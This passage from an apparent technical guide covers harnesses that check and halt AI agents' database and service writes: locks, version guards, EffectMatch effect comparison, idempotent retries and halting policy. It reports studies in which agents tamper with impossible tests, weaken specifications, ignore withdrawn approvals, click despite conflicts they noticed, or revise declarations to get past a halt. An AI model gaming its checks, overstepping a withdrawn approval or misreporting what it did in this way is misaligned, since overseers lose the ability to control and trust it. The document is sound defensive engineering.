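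The harness can also test whether a probe has changed anything. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when it inspects a computer after an agent has finished a task. The system may use only a fixed list of read operations, and it rejects arguments that could inject a shell command. It also computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the stored data, before and after the inspection. If the two digests differ, something wrote to the data in the meantime. One permitted operation, reading the clipboard, disturbs the screen, so the system runs it last.

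On a shared database, a digest may change simply because a colleague has saved something. The operator can rule this out by testing each type of probe on a copy that nobody else is using. A digest also covers only the data it was computed from, so it wouldn't show that a probe had sent a message.

Previews and trial runs can need more than read-only access. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real write, so a read-only account can't request a dry run. The harness should hold the write credential, keep it from the agent and use it only for requests in the fixed dry-run form. A trial run writes only to the copy of the database, so it needs a credential that the real database would reject.

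## Committing only if the state and the effects still match

Suppose every probe for the order task has passed and the harness is about to run the command. One of the 38 orders can still change in the meantime:

```
10:00:00   probe: order 20164 is pending, no payment    ->  match
10:00:02   a tester pays for order 20164 to try out the checkout
10:00:03   the command runs                             ->  cancels a paid order
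```

If the shop records the payment first and updates the order's status later, the command's filter, `status = 'pending'`, still selects the paid order. The check-to-write gap is the time between a check and the write it permits. Computer security researchers call a race in this gap time-of-check to time-of-use, and have studied it for decades, mostly in file systems. Agents make the gap longer because a model may take several seconds between reading and acting.

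### How long the gap is for agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of this race in AI agents. They took 66 tasks from an existing test suite covering banking, Slack, travel and office software. In 56 of them, the intended sequence of calls read something and later relied on it being unchanged. Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
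- An automatic monitor, based on GPT-4o's judgement of which pairs of tools were risky, recognized 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned.
- Fused tools ran both calls of a risky pair in a row, without returning to the model in between.

With all three in place, the average gap shrank by 95%, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Both shares seem low given that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. They may count only the vulnerable runs that the monitor recognized, since 14% of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12% of 66. If so, they leave out most of the vulnerable runs. The shorter gap is the more reliable result, although another program can still write to a database within 0.08 seconds.

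Web pages also change while an agent is deciding what to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. All ten agents failed every case in which a price, a stock level or a one-time code changed or expired. Seven also clicked on the wrong thing when the layout shifted. The other three avoided this by selecting the page element instead of a position on the screen.

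Jiang and colleagues then had one of these agents record changes to the page while it planned and check the record just before each click. This prevented the failure in all 14 cases, each run ten times, whereas a warning in the prompt made no difference. The page could still change unnoticed in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, but without the check it could do so throughout about 10 seconds of planning. The check also causes false halts, because pages often change for harmless reasons such as a new advertisement.

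Coding agents have the same problem when somebody else edits a file between the agent's read and its write. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compared three command-line coding tools. Claude Code's own write tool rejects a write based on an outdated read, but those of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrite the newer text. Shell commands overwrite it in all three. In 99 valid runs with real models, the other person's edit survived every time, because the model read the file again or only appended to it. That result is reassuring, but a harness can't rely on models behaving this way when a write can't be undone.

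### Making the check and the write one step

A shorter gap between the check and the write makes collisions rarer. To rule them out, the system that stores the data has to perform both atomically, as one step that no other change can interrupt. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a case where this didn't happen. One agent session queued a write to a file for approval, and a second session changed the file in the meantime. After the approval, the software checked the user, path, operation type and permission, but not the file's version, and overwrote the newer contents. Comparing the versions first would have helped, but another change could still have arrived between the comparison and the write.

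The most direct remedy is a lock. In PostgreSQL, the harness could lock the 38 orders, repeat its probes and then write:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id IN (20117, 20164, ...) FOR UPDATE;
   (the harness repeats its probes)
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id IN (20117, 20164, ...);
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` makes any other transaction that tries to change these rows wait until the current one ends, so the harness should take the lock only after the model has finished reasoning.

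The other common remedies don't block anyone in advance. They attach a test to the write itself:

```
version:      UPDATE ... WHERE id = 20164 AND version = 7;
conditions:   UPDATE ... WHERE id = 20164 AND status = 'pending';
```

The first line checks the order's version number, which goes up with every change. If the harness read the order at version 7 and somebody has changed it since, the command matches no row and does nothing. Many web services offer the same check through a request header called `If-Match`. The second line checks only the facts that matter for the action, so a colleague's note on the order wouldn't stop the cancellation.

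Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these guards on PostgreSQL, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting a role. A second program changed the data exactly in the gap. Some of its changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless:

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Blocked after a harmless change | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
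| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if nothing in the whole system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Write only if the row's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the listed conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the row, check, write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The separate check did no better than having no guard because the test was designed as the worst case, with the change always coming right after the check. When changes came at random times, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check was unsafe in 66% of attempts under one of the heavier loads. A last-moment check is therefore still well worth making if a service offers no atomic operation. The lock allowed the most completions because the other program had to wait until after the action to make its change.

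The version number has to come from the harness's own record of what it read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its proposal instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when they used the harness's number. Small models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the row's version after the other program changed it.

People who list conditions, however, can forget one. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired. The conditional write let all five through, while the version check stopped the three that had changed the row itself. Version numbers therefore make sense where a false halt causes little disruption, and conditions make sense where harmless changes are frequent and people understand the rules well.

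The remaining two hazards were in other tables, and this is also the difficulty with the paid order. The condition "no row in `payments`" concerns a different table from the one that the command changes. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one program deletes a file's record while another adds a reference to it. They put the condition "no references exist" into the delete command:

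| When the reference arrived | Condition in the command | Both programs lock the file's row first |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the delete began | 0 of 100 deletions went through | 0 of 100 |
| Still being saved when the delete began | 100 of 100 went through | 0 of 100 |

The condition failed in the second row because the command read a snapshot of the data taken before the other program finished. In the order task, the payment service would therefore also have to lock an order before recording a payment for it. Alternatively, both programs could use PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, `SERIALIZABLE`, where the database detects such conflicts and cancels one of the transactions.

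A tool that combines the check and the write in one call closes the gap between them if the service carries out the call as a transaction. If the tool instead sends two requests in quick succession, as it might with two separate Slack calls, the gap is shorter but the state can still change during it.

### Plans and approvals that go stale

Some actions wait much longer than a few seconds between check and write. Terraform can save a plan to a file for someone to review and apply later. It refuses to apply the plan if its state file has changed since the plan was saved. This resembles the third guard in the table above, so even a harmless change makes the plan stale. The check covers only what the state file records. If a colleague changes a server directly on the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same and Terraform still accepts the plan.

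When agents work for hours, discarding everything after any change would waste a lot of work. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) suggests that each agent submit its work as a proposal, with a list of the policies, facts, and model and tool versions it relied on. A central service compares this list with the current state when the proposal arrives. If an item on the list has changed, the service refuses the proposal and the agent redoes the affected work. Proposals that did not rely on the changed item can proceed.

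In Salas's prototype, agents had completed the legal and tax checks for a new supplier when the tax rule changed. In all three runs, only the tax check ran again. The method fails if an agent leaves a dependency off its list, because the service checks only listed dependencies for changes. It also covers only writes that pass through the central service. In another test, eight writes bypassed the service through direct access to the target system. A separate log revealed all eight, but only after they had happened.

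An approval can become invalid even when the data stays the same. Suppose the team lead approves cancelling the 38 orders, then withdraws the approval while the agent prepares the command. Every order still has the version that the harness read, so a version check passes.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied how five models behave in this situation. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. During each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 per model, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change:

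| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests. The stronger models almost always respected a withdrawal of approval they were told about. But when they had to look it up themselves, only GPT-5.6 Sol did so consistently. The harness should therefore check the approval itself, in the same step as the write.

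If the approval is stored in another service, the database can't lock it. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived token from the approval service that names the exact change. The database uses up the token in the same transaction as the write. A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the approval first, so it should expire quickly.

The approval must also name the version of the data it was given for. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. Approval 3 is still valid but was given for version 7, and approval 4 was given for version 8 but has been withdrawn. If a harness checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval that matches the current version, both checks pass, although no valid approval covers version 8.

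### Effects that no earlier check can show

Even with a lock and a correct probe, the write itself may do more than the command mentions. These hidden effects have several sources:

| Source | Command | Hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | cancel an order | the database puts the goods back into stock |
| Cascade | delete a test account | the database also deletes every order that refers to the account |
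| Server logic | call the shop's cancellation service | the service refunds the buyer and sends an email |

A better approver can't solve this if the evidence isn't available before the action. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of tasks, each with a clean version and a version with a hidden effect. The two versions looked identical to an approver beforehand, so any consistent approver had to treat them alike. An approver that admits x clean tasks therefore also admits x hidden effects and can stop at most 38 − x. GPT-5.6 Sol admitted 8 clean tasks and stopped 30 hidden effects, which is the limit. A check of the actual effects admitted all 38 clean tasks and stopped all 38 hidden effects.

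To make such a check before any damage is done, the harness needs a held write, which is made on the real system but not yet committed. This avoids the errors that a trial run on a copy can produce when the copy differs from the real system.

However, a transaction can't hold back every effect. The harness has to refuse any `COMMIT` in the agent's own command, and also `DROP TABLE` on MySQL and MariaDB, where that statement commits the open transaction. In PostgreSQL, a rollback doesn't return the numbers a sequence has issued, which can leave gaps in order numbers, for example. A rollback also won't reverse a trigger's call to an outside service.

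### EffectMatch and invoice 4711

EffectMatch, the system by Zhang and colleagues that compares effects as multisets, is the most complete version of this step so far. In their main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger that also inserts a notification. With A again for the approved effects and E for the actual ones:

```
A  =  {{ invoice 4711: pending -> paid }}
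E  =  {{ invoice 4711: pending -> paid,  insert notification for 4711 }}
```

On PostgreSQL, EffectMatch handles the invoice as follows:

1. The application fixes A and ties it to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If the company blocklists the supplier after the approval, the state no longer matches and EffectMatch refuses to run the command.
2. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before anything runs. A retry or a second process then finds it spent, even after a crash.
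3. It certifies the observation boundary, which means establishing that it can see or block every lasting change the command might cause.
4. It locks the tables inside the boundary, reads their contents and runs the command in an open transaction. The locks stay in place until the end, which closes the check-to-write gap for these tables.
5. It collects E from a log that records every write to these tables, whether the command or a trigger made it. PostgreSQL can postpone some triggers until the commit, so EffectMatch first forces them to run. Otherwise, they would fire after the comparison.
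6. It compares E with A. Here, the notification is extra, so it rolls back both writes and the invoice stays "pending".
7. If E and A had been equal, it would have issued a permit for this particular transaction, checked everything once more and committed.

The comparison has three possible verdicts. Zhang and colleagues call them exact, diverged and indeterminate, which correspond to match, mismatch and undetermined:

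```
match           the record of E is complete, and E = A
mismatch        the record of E is complete, and E ≠ A
undetermined    the record of E may be incomplete
```

The hard part is ensuring that the log is complete. A log with one entry doesn't prove that only one change happened, because a trigger might have written to a table that nobody logs. This is why step 3 certifies the boundary. EffectMatch classifies the routes by which the database account could cause a lasting change as observed, blocked or neither. The operation doesn't start if any route is neither observed nor blocked, such as an unknown database function, a link to another database, or a channel that notifies other programs.

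The operator sets the boundary in advance, independently of the agent's proposed action. For the three database tasks in the experiments, the boundary covered 11 to 13 tables, including some not mentioned in the task. If EffectMatch had monitored only the invoices table, it would have missed the notification.

The permit in step 7 prevents a program from committing a different version from the one EffectMatch checked. Each permit works only once. In one test, EffectMatch checked a version of the invoice marked "paid" and issued a permit for it. The test program then presented the permit with a version marked "cancelled", and EffectMatch refused it.

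### What EffectMatch stopped

Zhang and colleagues first tested EffectMatch on 3 database tasks and 12 business tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task normally and with deliberate faults, such as a hidden extra write, a missing row, a repeated call or a changed amount. The faults produced 27 wrong results in the database tasks and 117 in the business tasks. EffectMatch rejected all of them and saved the results of all 45 clean runs.

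Ordinary safeguards did much worse. On the database tasks, a rule checker that read the SQL let all 27 wrong results through, because triggers caused the faults and the SQL was unchanged. On the business tasks, discarding the work whenever a tool reported an error stopped none of the 117 wrong results and discarded 12 correct ones, where a repeated call had caused an error message but done no damage.

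A larger comparison covered 206 business tasks with three runs for each condition, or 618 runs per cell:

| | No check | Discard on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs that ended correctly | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after an omitted call | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated call | 138 | 138 | 0 |

These perfect scores depend heavily on where the expected outcome came from. In EffectMatch, the application supplies it, not the agent. For the first 15 tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand from the request and the initial data, before anything ran. They selected business tasks whose requests left no choices open, and covered only 3 of the 21 database tasks in the public collection they drew on. For the 206 tasks, the target was the saved result of an earlier clean run, so that comparison tests whether EffectMatch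 enforces a known correct answer, which is rarely available for a new request.

The faults were also inside the boundary. A full comparison of a known set of tables is almost certain to find any difference in them, so the experiments mainly show that the design works as intended. They don't measure how often an agent's real mistakes would produce a difference from a specification that people wrote in advance.

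EffectMatch also worked with live agents. In 54 runs with three agent setups, every agent produced the correct result, and EffectMatch initially saved 51 of those results. The other three runs ended without triggering the final check, but they succeeded after Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem and reran them.

Removing one part at a time gives a better idea of what each part is for. In every case, the complete system stopped all the faults, and the reduced one let all of them through:

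| Part removed | What got through |
|---|---|
| Comparison of effects | 27 wrong database results and 117 wrong business results |
| Complete record of effects | 20 hidden extra writes |
| Check of who issued the approval | 20 approvals from the wrong source |
| One-use rule for approvals | 20 repeated actions on an outside service |
| Link between approval and execution | 9 database and 36 business runs that used an approval meant for another execution |
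| Link between permit and checked result | 20 swapped results |
| Fresh certificate just before the commit | 20 commits after the account had gained new permissions |
| Saved record of a mismatch | 20 follow-up actions that should not have run |

In several of these tests, including the 45 runs with an approval meant for another execution, the data came out exactly as approved. Comparing effects alone would have passed those runs, so a harness also has to check that the declaration belongs to the action being taken.

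### When a service can't hold a write

Most online services don't offer an open transaction. Zhang and colleagues sort systems into three classes according to how much control the harness has:

| Class | Example | Before the write takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotable | database transaction, draft that somebody can publish later | the harness sees the actual effects and can discard them | it confirms that the commit went through |
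| Mediated | payment service that only the harness can reach | the harness builds the request itself from the declaration | it reads the result back, but can't undo it |
| Opaque | any other outside service | the harness can restrict the requests that pass through it | it looks at whatever evidence there is |

In the mediated class, the agent never sends the request, so it can't add a field that nobody approved. The service can still do something unexpected with a correct request. In both lower classes, the harness detects a mismatch only after the effect has occurred, so it can stop later steps but can't prevent the effect.

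Zhang and colleagues tested reading results back on GitHub by running each of eight kinds of change to an issue five times. After every change, the harness fetched the issue again and compared its title, text, state, labels and assignees with the intended values. All 40 clean runs matched. When something else had altered the title, the harness detected the mismatch in all 40 runs, and when it couldn't fetch the issue, it blocked the next step in all 40. The comparison couldn't establish who had changed the title. It also covered only those five fields, so it wouldn't have detected an email that GitHub sent to people watching the issue.

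The harness can also hold back the request instead of the effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's file changes to a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the changes and messages together before saving or sending anything. In one test, a routine cleanup command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to use, so a sandbox would have let it run. In the copy, the command deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

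Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they did any harm, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that appear only over several steps, which favours a system that checks whole tasks. An outbox also holds only what passes through it. The 38 cancellation emails wait there if the agent writes them itself, but go out immediately if the shop's server sends them in response to the cancellation.

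### When the reply gets lost

A timeout leaves the harness without a result to compare, and sending the request again could pay a supplier twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a simple rule for this case, which is to check before retrying:

```
send the request with key k
if the reply is unclear:
     wait, then look up whether the change is there
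          there        ->  done, don't send again
          not there    ->  send again with the same key k
          can't tell   ->  wait and look again
```

The key k is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Some services don't support such keys, and for those the lookup is the only protection against repeated requests.

The experiment consisted of 300 runs of a small Gemini model in a simulated environment. The agent either activated a customer's account or recorded an invoice. The simulator added timeouts, changes that became visible only after a delay, half-finished writes and conflicts with other programs. At the highest fault level, a timeout had a probability of 35% and a delay 25%. Each cell of the table summarizes 25 runs:

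| Task | Fault level | Success, plain retry → check first | Duplicate actions, plain retry → check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| | medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| | high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record invoice | low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| | medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| | high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

Checking first reduced duplicates at every level. The paper describes all six reductions as statistically significant, but by its own figures only four are. The reductions at the low and medium levels of the first task narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The comparison also favors the new method, because the instructions for plain retry told the agent not to check anything or use keys. Success rates alone would not have revealed most of the duplication. With plain retry at the high level, 96% of the invoice runs ended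 correctly, yet 76% had written something twice along the way.

Delayed visibility probably causes some of the remaining duplicates, because a finished change can look missing and the harness then sends the request again. Retrying was also linked to more duplicates in a separate, smaller test. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, while those that checked and then retried succeeded in about 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that a retry is often not worth the risk.

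In this experiment, the key depended on the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. If the user wanted two identical payments in the same slot, both could get the same key, and the service would drop the second. If the harness recomputed the key for a late retry, the slot might have changed, and the service would treat the retry as a new payment. It is safer to create one random key for each declared effect and store it with the declaration. If the service doesn't support such keys and the lookup remains unclear, the verdict is undetermined and the harness shouldn't resend the request.

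## Halting when there is a mismatch

A halt can stop a single write or everything that touches the same data. How far it should reach depends on what the mismatch has put in doubt. For the cancellation of the 38 test orders, the choices would be:

| What stops | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This write | a probe contradicts the declaration, and nothing has changed yet | the filter selects 41 orders instead of 38 |
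| The steps that depend on it | the write had other effects than the agent declared | the agent was about to return the goods to stock, but a trigger has already done so |
| The whole task | the agent has misunderstood the request or the system | the connection leads to production |
| Other agents that use the same data | the mismatch concerns something they rely on too | somebody has added a trigger to `orders` |

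In all four cases, the agent should normally keep its read access so it can find out what went wrong. The system by He and colleagues has a strict mode that can block useful reads. While the agent is cancelling RES123, it may make only the next call in its plan, so it can't look up RES456 even if the user asked for that too. The more permissive mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

### Why the harness has to stop the agent

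Agents often notice a problem and carry on, so instructing an agent to stop when it notices a mismatch may not be enough. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool and up to eight actions to answer each question. In some runs, the tool returned only paragraphs about other questions. The agents whose judgments they recorded called 97–100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but got 114 right when forced to answer.

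Telling the agents more didn't solve the problem:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt states how many actions are left | the three smallest models mostly answer on the last action, even when the limit doubles to 16 |
| The prompt states the rule "answer after five useless results" | two of four open models follow it, but only partly |
| The agent sees its running count of useless results | the three models tested don't stop on the count |
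| The harness leaves only the "answer" action after five useless results | stopping follows the evidence in every model |

Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on a failing source rose from 0.40 to 0.51 when the rule was enforced. It was the only model that had already stopped in response to the evidence to some extent without the rule. A useless search does little harm, so agents might stop more readily before a harmful write. The rule can also make an agent give up just before a source recovers.

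Agents that operate apps show a similar gap. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju et al., 2026) tested them on instructions that made no sense, such as clicking a delete button to save a file. GPT-5 correctly stopped on 4% of the instructions that contradicted themselves and 1% of those that the screen contradicted. When prompted to check feasibility before acting, it stopped on 51% and 48%. Some agents described the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. Newer models may do better, but a harness that withholds the write tools prevents the action whether or not the model would stop on its own.

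The halt also has to survive a restart. If the agent's process crashes, a scheduler may start a new copy with no record of the mismatch. EffectMatch, the system that compares effects before a commit, therefore saves its decision outside the process. In the invoice example by Zhang and colleagues, two new workers read the saved rejection, and the tasks that depended on the payment did not run. The record should also name the affected objects, so that the harness can block other agents from changing them. Bobadilla and colleagues keep their journal outside the agent's workspace and add an entry after every call, including refused ones. The agent can't edit the journal, and the entries remain if somebody kills the agent.

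### Responding to a halt

He and colleagues' system responds differently to three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor refuses a call before it runs | the model gets the reason and tries something else |
| The tool runs, but its result breaks the postcondition | the run ends |
| An approved call returns an error | the model gets the error and tries again |

Suppose the airline's agent tries to cancel RES123 before checking for flown legs. The monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The blocked call changed nothing, so the agent can make the check and safely try again. But if the cancel tool runs and returns a reservation that is still active, the tool's contract is wrong. He et al. end the run in this case because they used that contract to verify the rest of the plan and can no longer trust the verification.

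When the agent writes the postcondition, a failure more often means that the agent has misunderstood the tool. That is still a good reason to stop, because the agent's next declarations probably rest on the same misunderstanding. But if the harness has held the write, it can discard the change and treat the mismatch like a refused call. The right response therefore depends on whether anything lasting has changed. The third response is also risky for writes, because a call that timed out may still have gone through.

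Explaining a refusal can help the agent finish the task. He and colleagues show it the reason and the remaining steps of its plan. Adding the monitor to a version that already had verified plans raised the share of airline tasks completed without breaking a rule from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. No run broke a rule with the monitor in place, as one would expect when the same rules are used for blocking and scoring. Enforcement can also prevent some tasks from being finished. On 43 file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the intended result in 30% without guardrails and 19% with the full system, although only 12% of the unguarded runs both succeeded and followed the rules.

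If only the declaration is wrong, as with the unpredicted `cancelled_at` date, a new declaration is enough. Undoing a completed write is an option if the operator has tested how to reverse it and nobody has since made changes that depend on it. The undo is also a write, so it needs its own declaration. If none of these responses is clearly safe, the harness should call a person and pass on the declaration, the evidence and a list of what has already changed.

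### False halts and tolerances

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 writes, of which 10 are wrong. The check catches 80% of the wrong writes and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones:

| | Wrong writes | Good writes |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 8 | about 20 |
| Allowed | 2 | about 970 |

Only 8 of the 28 halts, or 29%, stop a real error, because good writes are much more common than bad ones. Long tasks are also likely to be halted by mistake. If a task needs 50 good writes, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

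Tolerances can reduce the number of false halts, but they may let more errors through. A tolerance that cuts false halts from 20 to 5 but allows one more wrong write is worthwhile if the 15 avoided halts would have done more harm than that write. A tolerance for a single routine column, such as `cancelled_at`, is usually worthwhile. A percentage tolerance on the row count is more dangerous, because 0.5% of a deletion of 1.2 million log entries is 6,000 entries. The agent can often avoid needing one by fixing a cut-off time, so that new entries don't affect the count. If the count has to vary, the tolerance should allow variation only in the harmless direction, which for a deletion is usually fewer rows.

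The same numbers help to decide when to halt. Let p be the probability that the write is wrong, L the loss it would then cause and C the cost of stopping, including someone's time and the delay. If stopping prevents the whole loss, then

```
expected loss from going on   =  p × L
cost of halting               =  C
halt if  p × L > C,  or  L > C / p
```

In the example, p depends on the verdict:

| Verdict | Probability that the write is wrong | Halt if the loss exceeds | With C = $10 |
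|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 2 of 972, or 0.2% | 486 × C | $4,860 |
| Undetermined | 10 of 1,000, or 1% | 100 × C | $1,000 |
| Mismatch | 8 of 28, or 29% | 3.5 × C | $35 |

So a halt can be worthwhile even though most halts are false alarms. A write that could destroy $50,000 worth of data should go to a person even after a match, since the expected loss is still about $100. Once a write has taken effect, L covers only the further damage that stopping can prevent.

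The 1% for undetermined verdicts assumes that the missing evidence is unrelated to whether the write is wrong, which is often too optimistic. For example, a trigger that the harness can't observe makes both a hidden effect and an incomplete record more likely. If the verdict is undetermined before the write, the harness should hold the write and repeat the probe or query another source. If the verdict is still undetermined after a fixed number of attempts, a write that needs a full declaration should go to a person. A small, reversible write in the agent's own workspace can go ahead with a note in the log.

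If the harness is holding a write in an open transaction, it should discard the write while it waits, because the transaction's locks would block other users. After a change has left the database, EffectMatch stops dependent work whether the verdict is a mismatch or undetermined. A person or a later query can then determine what happened.

### Declarations rewritten to fit

An agent can defeat a halt without meaning to. In the earlier example with three wrongly flagged accounts, it would go like this:

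```
first declaration    38 orders, from the QA team's list
probe                41 orders                            ->  halt
second declaration   41 orders, from the is_test flag
probe                41 orders                            ->  match
```

The agent sees 41, assumes that it miscounted and corrects its declaration. The harness then cancels the orders of three real customers. Most halts may be false alarms, so revising the declaration is often the right response, which makes this mistake hard to spot. Hiding the probe's number would help only a little, because the agent can run the same count itself.

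Models that write formal specifications do something similar. *TrustedCode* (2026) reports that a model switched to the simplest specification when it couldn't prove a complex postcondition. A program verifier won't reject a specification for being too weak. The one in *Spec-Harness* (2026) accepted even the empty condition `ensures true`.

Coding agents don't always weaken a check to get past it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents removed 101 assertion lines from existing test files over 504 steps, but no agent's version of the tests passed when the originals failed. By contrast, when Bobadilla and colleagues gave two models impossible tests, the agents tampered with the tests in 16 of 400 runs. One model ended 72 of its 197 runs without changing any file. Agents are probably most likely to weaken a check when they can't find an honest way to satisfy it, which is also the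 situation after a correct halt.

The first countermeasure is to keep the original declaration and compare every revision with it. *DafnyPro* (2026) does something similar for a model that should only add annotations to a program. In one example, the model changed the line `b := a+1` to `b := a`. DafnyPro guards against such edits with a program that compares the model's version with the original. Comparing the declarations would show that the count has risen, three orders are new and the source has changed.

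The harness should also require a reason it can check. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract can keep an assessment binding and specify which new evidence permits reconsidering it. For example, "The QA team added three accounts this morning" is new evidence that the harness can check against the team's list, while "The correct count is 41" only repeats the probe's result.

Revisions also need a limit. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the chosen operation and its arguments fixed after a failed call. The model gets one chance to correct how it expressed the call before the system returns to its ordinary retry policy. A harness could likewise allow corrections of form while restricting changes to the objects or values.

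Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, explain mathematically why repeated revision can do harm. Let α be the probability that a revision fixes a wrong plan and β the probability that it spoils a right one. If the current plan is right with probability b, one more revision changes that probability by

```
(1 − b) × α  −  b × β
```

This is positive only if b is below α / (α + β). In the example above, 20 of the 28 halted writes were right, so b is 71%. Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong commands and spoils 20% of right ones. The limit is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%, and a revision would lower the share of correct commands from 71% to 66%. The checker may still accept a growing share of the commands, because its errors can hide the decline.

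In a test with school mathematics problems chosen to stress such loops, stopping by this rule gave correct final answers 60.6 percentage points more often than always making five repairs, and used 0.72 repairs on average. The rule needs estimates of α and β, which an operator could get by having people review some past halts. Until those estimates are available, a limit of one or two revisions is a reasonable default.

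Large revisions should go to a person, even if the count barely changes:

| Proposed revision | Response |
|---|---|
| Drop order 20164 because someone has paid for it | accept if a probe finds the payment |
| Add three orders and replace the QA team's list with the `is_test` flag | ask a person |
| Change the environment from staging to production | refuse, and stop the task |
| Allow changes to `cancelled_at` | ask the operator once, then apply the answer to later cancellations |

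Removing an object is usually safer than adding one, but if two payments must go out together, dropping one of them also needs approval.

### Stopping halfway

Stopping can sometimes be harmful. Suppose an agent is moving a million delivery addresses from the `orders` table to a new table in ten equal batches, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. If the harness halts the agent after the sixth batch, 600,000 addresses are only in the new table and 400,000 are only in the old one. A shop that reads only one of the tables will be missing addresses, so finishing the move or reversing it would be better than leaving it partly done.

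The best remedy is to plan the migration so that it can stop safely:

1. Copy all the addresses and leave the old table as it is.
2. Compare the two tables.
3. Switch the shop to the new table.
4. Delete the old addresses after a waiting period.

If the agent halts during the first two steps, the shop now keeps running on the old table. Orders that change during the copying must be written to both tables, or the comparison will show differences. The last step is the only one that can't be undone without a backup.

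The declaration for a task with several steps should list the states in which the task may stop. In the cancellation contract from He and colleagues, the reservation must end up either cancelled or unchanged because the rules forbid cancelling it. Before the first call, their software also rejects any plan that could get stuck between steps. If a migration can't avoid an unsafe intermediate state, the operator should prepare and test a procedure for leaving it, with its own declaration and probes. The harness can then run that procedure after a halt instead of letting the agent improvise.

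If the rest of the plan no longer works, someone has to decide whether to repair it, make a new plan or give up. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for this choice. It starts from the depth of the damage, which is the share of the remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. For ten steps, one broken step chosen at random affects, on average:

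| Plan | Steps to check again |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps | 1 |
| Two separate chains of five | 3 |
| One chain of ten | 5.5 |

With V for the value of finishing the task with the best new plan and W for the value of giving up, the three choices are worth:

```
repair     V  −  loss of quality  −  cost of repair  −  s × steps changed
replan     V  −  cost of a new plan  −  s × steps changed
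abandon    W
```

Here s is the penalty for changing one step of a plan that other people have approved or rely on. As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort and gives a worse plan, while the effort of making a new plan stays the same, so there is usually a depth beyond which replanning is better. In Tewari's numerical example, that depth is about 32% of the plan if s is zero and about 65% if s is 0.25. The main reason to keep a damaged plan is then that other people depend on it. For an agent with declarations, s includes the work of writing, testing and approving a new declaration for every changed step.

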